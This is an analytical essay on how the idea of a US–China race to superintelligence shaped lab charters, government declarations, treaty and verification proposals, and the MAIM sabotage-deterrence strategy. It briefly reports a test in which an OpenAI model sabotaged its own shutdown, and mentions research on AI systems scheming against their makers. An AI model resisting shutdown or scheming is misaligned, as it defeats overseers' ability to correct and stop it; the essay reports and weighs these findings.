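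For AI, the evidence is mixed. If China is not racing to superintelligence, Americans who hurry to beat it are responding to a mistaken belief. But the companies might have hurried just as much to beat one another. Similarly, DeepSeek had reason enough to copy the method behind o1 quickly, whether or not anyone was talking about a race, because OpenAI had shown that it worked.

The critics' two main claims, that China is not racing and that talk of a race can cause one, are also in tension. American officials and executives have talked about a race with China since 2017. If Beijing still has not joined one, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and others argue, there is less evidence that such talk is self-fulfilling. They could answer that the extreme version of the story, in which the first country to build superintelligence dominates the world, became popular in Washington only after ChatGPT appeared in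 late 2022. Rendall and colleagues treat the danger as a future one and advise the United States not to provoke a race that China has not yet entered.

Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark is weak evidence, and it concerns caution more than speed, but it describes a specific way American rhetoric could change Chinese policy.

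Better evidence would come from records of decisions. If China started a national project to build superintelligence, historians could check whether its planners cited American speeches, American systems or the economic benefits they expected. Even then, the effects of speeches would be hard to separate from the effects of actions. A Chinese official who responds to a ban on chip sales is responding to something America did, though talk of a race may have helped to bring about the ban. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment, the nationalist message did not raise support for military AI. This is slight evidence against a strong effect of such talk on ordinary people, but the experiment did not test officials.

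### Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. In 2024 she and several colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single epistemic community. They use "AI safety" more broadly than Dafoe did, including people in policy organisations as well as engineers.

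They looked at four places where this community forms and spreads its ideas:

- online forums and career advice;
- forecasts of AI progress;
- research papers on AI safety;
- competitions that offer prizes for work on the subject.

On their account, these activities reinforce one another. A student reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, finds the forums, takes career advice from people who use them, joins an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Moral conviction becomes hard to separate from claims to knowledge, because the people who think the danger is urgent also produce and judge the evidence for it.

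Brundage's careers guide came out through 80,000 Hours, and followers of effective altruism made up much of the audience for the Oxford centre's first fellowship. Dafoe helped run a survey of AI researchers and then cited its results as a reason to study AI governance. This was less circular than it looks because, although people in the network could choose the questions, most of those who answered were ordinary AI researchers from outside it.

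Ahmed and colleagues attribute much of the community's growth to philanthropy, particularly the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange collapsed in 2022. They note that the community survived the loss and expect it to keep its influence despite its critics, because its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Because the fund began four years after Dafoe released his research agenda, it can help explain why fear of AI spread so widely, but not how that fear became linked with the behaviour of states.

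Ahmed makes a stronger claim in the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. According to the episode's notes, the community sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency, and much of that urgency comes from American hostility to China, expressed as a fear that an authoritarian country will build artificial general intelligence first.

Most of the researchers whom Ahmed criticises were arguing against a race, so the early texts do not support this criticism as an account of how the race narrative began. Armstrong and colleagues wrote about "teams" and named no country. Tomasik hoped that Americans and Chinese would stop caring which government won. Brundage warned newcomers not to stir up rivalry, and Ding set out to correct exaggerated fears of China in a report from Oxford.

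Yet their ideas were useful to people who wanted a race. Amadori and colleagues divide current opinion into three "doctrines", two of which, dominance and extinction, overlap heavily. Believers in either one agree that AI may soon improve itself at great speed and overpower every army, and differ mainly over whether its makers could control it. Someone who accepts Bostrom's account of how powerful superintelligence would be, but not his doubts about controlling it, has a strong reason to build it first. Some people close to the AI safety movement now hold a version of this view. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has argued that democracies must stay ahead of China. Ahmed's claim fits this later period much better than 2013.

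### A field that reviews its own work

People who take the community's concerns seriously now criticize its insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers, donors and company staff cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and often live together or date one another. Many publish on the forum LessWrong instead of in journals. Working on the subject professionally is not enough to join its more selective sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, which admits people who have earned the trust of existing members.

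People may mistake agreement among friends for independent confirmation. The publication Transformer quotes a paper on AI systems that appear to scheme against their makers. The paper compares such research with studies of ape language 50 years ago, when scientists saw what they hoped to see. It treats the risk of scheming as serious and calls for stricter evidence for that reason.

Researchers defend publishing outside conferences on practical grounds. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. For a long time most academics also dismissed AI risk as a fringe subject, so the people who cared about it had little choice but to review each other's work.

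This defence suits experiments on the latest AI systems better than it suits arguments about states, because the case for expecting a race did not go out of date in three months. Armstrong and colleagues' model was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, three years after it first appeared as an institute report, and the delay did not weaken it. Historians of arms control or specialists in Chinese politics could have examined the argument at any time in the 2000s, and it would have been stronger or more modest if more of them had.

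### Extreme risks and present harms

Another objection is that attention to extinction leaves less for the people AI harms today. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) complains that superintelligence is now treated as humanity's most urgent question, above democratic governance, the environment and corporate accountability. O'Sullivan gives the example of warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates. He argues that governments increasingly direct their effort towards superintelligence, which is still theoretical, even though these workers' suffering is real.

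To assess the scholarship behind such fears, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many made bold claims with little support, and some defined dangerous AI by qualities such as consciousness that nobody knows how to test for. Few considered who owns the technology or the infrastructure it runs on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that this kind of speculation gets in the way of regulating the harms AI already causes.

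Their reading supports the complaint about quality. A major limitation is that they left out books, institute reports and online forums, where much of the influential work on AI risk appeared, so their sample may not represent what policymakers read. Their reading gives less support to the conclusion about regulation, because academic papers can't show what a government would have done without them.

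O'Sullivan's own examples suggest that laws can address both kinds of harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, discrimination and labour as well as the most powerful models, and the European Union's AI Act regulates present uses and devotes a section to systemic risks. O'Sullivan replies that the toughest obligations in the American order applied to the largest models, which is a fair criticism of how the order divided its effort. But the workers might not have had stronger protection even if nobody had worried about superintelligence, because companies had their own reasons to oppose such protection.

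Some critics also group together people who disagree. Bareis and colleagues credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen wrote an essay against AI safety regulation in which he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk from AI. His argument could be used equally well against rules meant to prevent human extinction and rules meant to protect warehouse workers, because either might slow American companies.

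## How laboratories and governments have used the argument

Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese project, and a year later his company, OpenAI, promised that it would stop competing in some circumstances. Both were based on the assumption that developers were heading for a race.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building the technology first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

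Armstrong and colleagues had suggested merging projects in 2013, for much the same reason. In their model, a merger reduces the number of teams, and it also removes enmity if the merged teams care equally about each other's success. Under the charter, however, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough. The clause did not require it to stop competing with a rival it distrusted, so it could compete for years without having to step aside. The charter also committed the company to staying at the cutting edge of AI, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough.

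OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the things that kept the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. The newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits it, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not specify what would trigger this cooperation or promise that OpenAI would give anything up.

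Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them down when needed. They thought it necessary partly because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". Yet OpenAI plans to speed up its own research before such an organisation exists. One of the three main goals they set for the company is to build an automated AI researcher, and they think AI may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. The early writers feared that this kind of work would cause an intelligence explosion. Altman and Pachocki answer that making AI safe is itself a hard research problem that people will need AI's help to solve.

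### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, reached what the UK government (2023) called a world-first agreement. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they accepted that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and that people might have trouble controlling them. They also agreed that many of the risks cross borders and call for cooperation.

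The declaration shares Dafoe's concern about harm that crosses borders, but it does not mention a race. The governments promised to study the risks together, support a network of researchers and meet again, but the declaration sets no limits on AI and provides for no inspections. Leaving out the rivalry probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign, but it also meant that neither had to give up anything.

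Two months before the summit, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote the speech as a sign that politicians were starting to recognise the risk. The words come almost exactly from a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, had published that May. Leading scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement, which did not mention rival states either.

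Druzin and colleagues argue that countries already have a legal duty to act on AI risk. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not delay preventing serious harm just because the science is uncertain. Governments would then not need to agree on a new obligation, but a country that fears its rival will ignore the duty still has a reason to develop AI quickly.

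### Proposals for a treaty and how to check it

Later proposals go further than Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence, and people at MIRI want an international body with the power to stop large training runs. Ferguson recommends a Cold War-style détente between the United States and China, based on arms control for AI. He thinks slower competition between them would also give the leading American companies less reason to behave ruthlessly. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the laboratories have become powers in their own right, able to change global security faster than governments can write rules.

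All of these depend on verification, which Shulman and Armstrong expected to be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the most detailed recent treatment, examines a modest bargain in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing, and let monitors watch it. Each could keep improving its AI but could not take the other by surprise.

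Part of this looks feasible, because large data centres are easy to see and specially designed chips might be able to prove how much work they had done without revealing the method. But the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control generally applies here too. The records that show compliance might also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers, or which sites do military work. A government that fears this will hand over less information, which leaves more doubt about cheating and leads opponents of the treaty to demand more intrusive inspections. Better AI can make the problem worse, because while it helps inspectors spot violations, it also helps spies draw conclusions from the same data.

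Daley compares this with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Governments, not scientists, chose these numbers, based on how much doubt each was prepared to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

Inspectors might also discover a forbidden training run only after it has finished, when they could no longer prevent anyone from copying the model. The threshold would need revising as developers learned to do more with less computing. A country that expects a lasting advantage from a large lead would have little reason to allow monitoring. Daley assumes that both governments want the bargain and asks only whether they could make it work.

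The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in RAND's collection of papers on the race, think arms control cannot separate military from civilian AI as they now exist, because the two are often identical. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to carry distinct hardware, watermarks or safety features. Companies would join to keep access to profitable markets. The cartel's rules would make a future agreement easier to check, but would do little about a civilian laboratory that lost control of its own system.

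### Careful developers who want to lead

The fear that a careless developer will win the race can also be a reason to enter it. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 describes the company's work as a calculated bet. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Yudkowsky's local strategy of 2008 rested on a similar hope.

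The 2013 race model gives a reason to doubt the bet. With maximum enmity, a µ of 1 and no information, adding a third equal team raises the probability of disaster from one-half to two-thirds. Supporters of the bet can answer that every team in the model cuts corners whenever that gives it an advantage, while theirs would not, but their team would still have to keep up with rivals that do. Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, argues in the RAND collection that commercial competition is already leading companies to skimp on safety and security.

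Governments can try to lengthen a lead by holding others back. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Dafoe's concern about close races would support seeking a large lead. But officials justified the controls mainly as a way to slow China's military modernisation. The controls also do not require American companies to use any of the time gained to work on safety.

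### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, connected an American lead in AI with safety. In June 2024 he published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues for an American victory.

Aschenbrenner starts from military power, with the Gulf War of 1991 as his example. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground campaign. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military research into less than ten years, a lead of one to three years would be as decisive. With a fast enough intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough. He thinks the leading country could even find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons, for example by tracking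 its submarines and sending in swarms of tiny drones.

He also argues that China can compete. It was already making good enough chips, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. It could steal the rest because American laboratories were so poorly guarded.

Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would make safety easier, because a country in the middle of an intelligence explosion may need to pause for six months to make sure it can control the next system. It could do that and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government worried enough to sign would also understand what it could gain by breaking out of it. He wants democracies to win, then impose safety rules on everyone else. Shulman and Armstrong had described this possibility in 2011.

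Unlike many who argue for winning the race, Aschenbrenner still takes the danger of accidents seriously. He is less thorough about the danger that the winners would abuse their power. He admits that anyone with superintelligence would be tempted to crush opposition, but trusts the American constitution to prevent it, whereas Shulman and Armstrong had warned that any national monopoly might end in permanent tyranny. His argument also depends on the leading country using its lead to work on safety, but a government that had just spent years telling the public that every month mattered might find it hard to pause for six months.

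*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, objects that he presents a choice as a fact. It argues that portraying AI as a matter of national survival helps bring about the contest he describes, by displacing the view that AI threatens humanity as a whole. Aschenbrenner could reply that China will notice the value of superintelligence whatever Americans write.

### "Winning the Race"

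Rendall and colleagues report that in November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence. Shulman and Armstrong had earlier used nearly the same phrase as a warning.

The next administration also wanted to win, but defined winning more broadly. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the title "Winning the Race", says that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It compares this contest with the space race. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The plan addresses some dangers, with measures on biological weapons and on making AI more reliable, but it treats regulation mainly as an obstacle. Its case for winning leaves out the early writers' fear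 that speed itself might cause a catastrophe.

The plan disappoints some people who want to beat China for other reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) complain that it mentions China only twice and ignores China's political aims. They believe that Beijing would sign a treaty intending to cheat, while American courts would force American companies to comply, and they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They argue that inspections would not help because the same AI model can write a legal brief and then plan a fraud without any visible change. They want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, software and skilled people, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

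On enforcement, they report that Singapore charged three men over a scheme to misstate where servers with restricted chips were going, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. They take this as proof that a treaty would fail, but their own policy of denying chips to China also depends on knowing where the chips are. If officials can track chips well enough to do that, inspectors might be able to count them under a treaty. If officials can't, both policies would be hard to enforce.

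Dodge and Hochberg also describe a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 runs out of 100, and in 7 out of 100 even when told to allow it. They conclude that AI is beginning to act to protect itself. This might seem a reason for caution, but it does not change their advice to hurry. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the section that contains these figures.)

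### Deterrence by sabotage

A third group thinks neither a treaty nor a victory is realistic at present. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rivals deter one another by threatening to wreck any project that comes too close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt and Wang had both been prominent advocates of beating China in AI.

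They call the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. It works as follows:

1. A country prepares to let AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, which could lead to superintelligence quickly.
2. Its rivals expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of what it builds. They cannot accept either outcome.
3. They watch the project and sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks and if necessary moving on to physical attacks on data centres or power supplies.
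4. Because each country expects this response, none makes a bid for superintelligence alone.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. MAIM instead relies on attacking the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. They point out that the saboteurs need not reveal who they are, since a government that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back no matter who would sabotage it.

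Hendrycks and colleagues keep more of the early argument than most advocates of winning the race do. They accept that a lead could be decisive, that AI might improve itself rapidly, and that some competitors would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. They reject a voluntary halt because nobody could verify it. They leave out the early argument's concern with trust. Armstrong and colleagues wanted to reduce enmity between teams, while MAIM would work between governments that expected the worst of each other.

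In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with China as the threatened country. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack the American project seriously enough to delay it by six months. If it attacks, he gives a 60 per cent chance that America will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these rough guesses gives about 25 per cent, so the full sequence is unlikely even though each step is plausible.

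Several objections to MAIM concern the speed of AI progress. If AI went from doing its own research to superintelligence in days or weeks, as the critic David Abecassis thinks possible, rivals would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take months or years. If progress were very slow, a country that was behind might catch up without needing sabotage. MAIM therefore works best at moderate speeds, where Bostrom thought there could be either one winner or several.

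Researchers at RAND also doubt whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a country ends up without superintelligence whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that tries would also have to pay to protect its data centres, and that early, limited attacks could push it towards safer methods. Others say that AI advances too gradually for anyone to tell when an attack is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work, since America has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response.

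The most serious objection is that sabotage might start a war. Delaney lists possible attacks ranging from hacking to assassinating researchers, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys and isolated communications, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons has much less to fear from coming second in the race. But Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still lead to an attack.

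Supporters of deterrence and people who want to win the AI race would give laboratories opposite advice about security. Aschenbrenner wants strict security so that China cannot steal a model. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM, a deterrence proposal, should not want the strongest protection, because rivals need to be able to see into a project and disrupt it. They should also want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

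### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

American policy in 2026 is closest to the case for winning. In March the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create any new body to regulate AI. In May President Trump postponed an order on testing new models, saying that America was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. According to Ferguson, the version he signed on 2 June only asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release.

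Trump's tone has since changed more than his policy. In September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). His condition about China shows the early writers' collective action problem from the position of a participant, who would accept some precautions but not if they let a rival get ahead.

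China officially favours international rules. In July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to promote joint rules and the sharing of technology. This is not a proposal to stop AI development, and it would suit a country that is behind. Dodge and Hochberg regard it as an attempt to write the rules and slow America down. They may be right, but a country in that position also has honest reasons to want limits on the leader, so the proposal is not evidence of whether China would keep a bargain.

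The United States and China do discuss AI. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Reuters described a dispute at talks in July 2026 about copying AI models through distillation, which Chinese officials defended as a standard technique. The two countries have no agreement to limit the training of advanced AI, and the rules on autonomous weapons that governments have agreed to start drafting would not cover training.

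### Influence or resemblance

Governments have competed over technology for centuries, so an official could want to beat China at AI without having read Bostrom. The fear that hurrying could make the winner lose control of the AI is much more distinctive. A text that expresses this fear is more likely to have been influenced by the early researchers, especially if its writers had dealings with them.

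| Text or policy | Danger of losing control through haste | Connection with the early researchers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Central | OpenAI's co-founder Sutskever had signed the Asilomar principles |
| US chip controls, 2022 | Not a stated reason | People from the network had worked in government, but their part is unclear |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Loss of control, but not haste | British ministers had repeated the Center for AI Safety's words |
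| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | A main reason for wanting a lead | Aschenbrenner had worked for the FTX Future Fund and OpenAI |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | A reason for sabotage | Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety |
| "Winning the Race", 2025 | Not a reason for delay | None apparent |
| Dodge and Hochberg, 2026 | Mentioned, without effect on the advice | None apparent |

Personal connections do not prove that an idea passed from one person to another. The charter credits feedback from people outside OpenAI but does not name them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Alan Turing and I. J. Good on machines that improve themselves, so they and Bostrom may partly have drawn on the same older sources. Hendrycks did present the paper to the early researchers' successors, though, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on an AI safety forum with extra comments for its readers.

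Word choice also offers some evidence of who drew on the earlier literature about superintelligence. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and observes that people who favour racing usually avoid it. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a decisive economic and military advantage. The claim is nearly the same, and both men knew the literature, so they probably drew on it. Dodge and Hochberg rely instead on Colin Gray, a strategist who was writing about arms races in 1972, and could have reached their conclusion without any of the writing on superintelligence.
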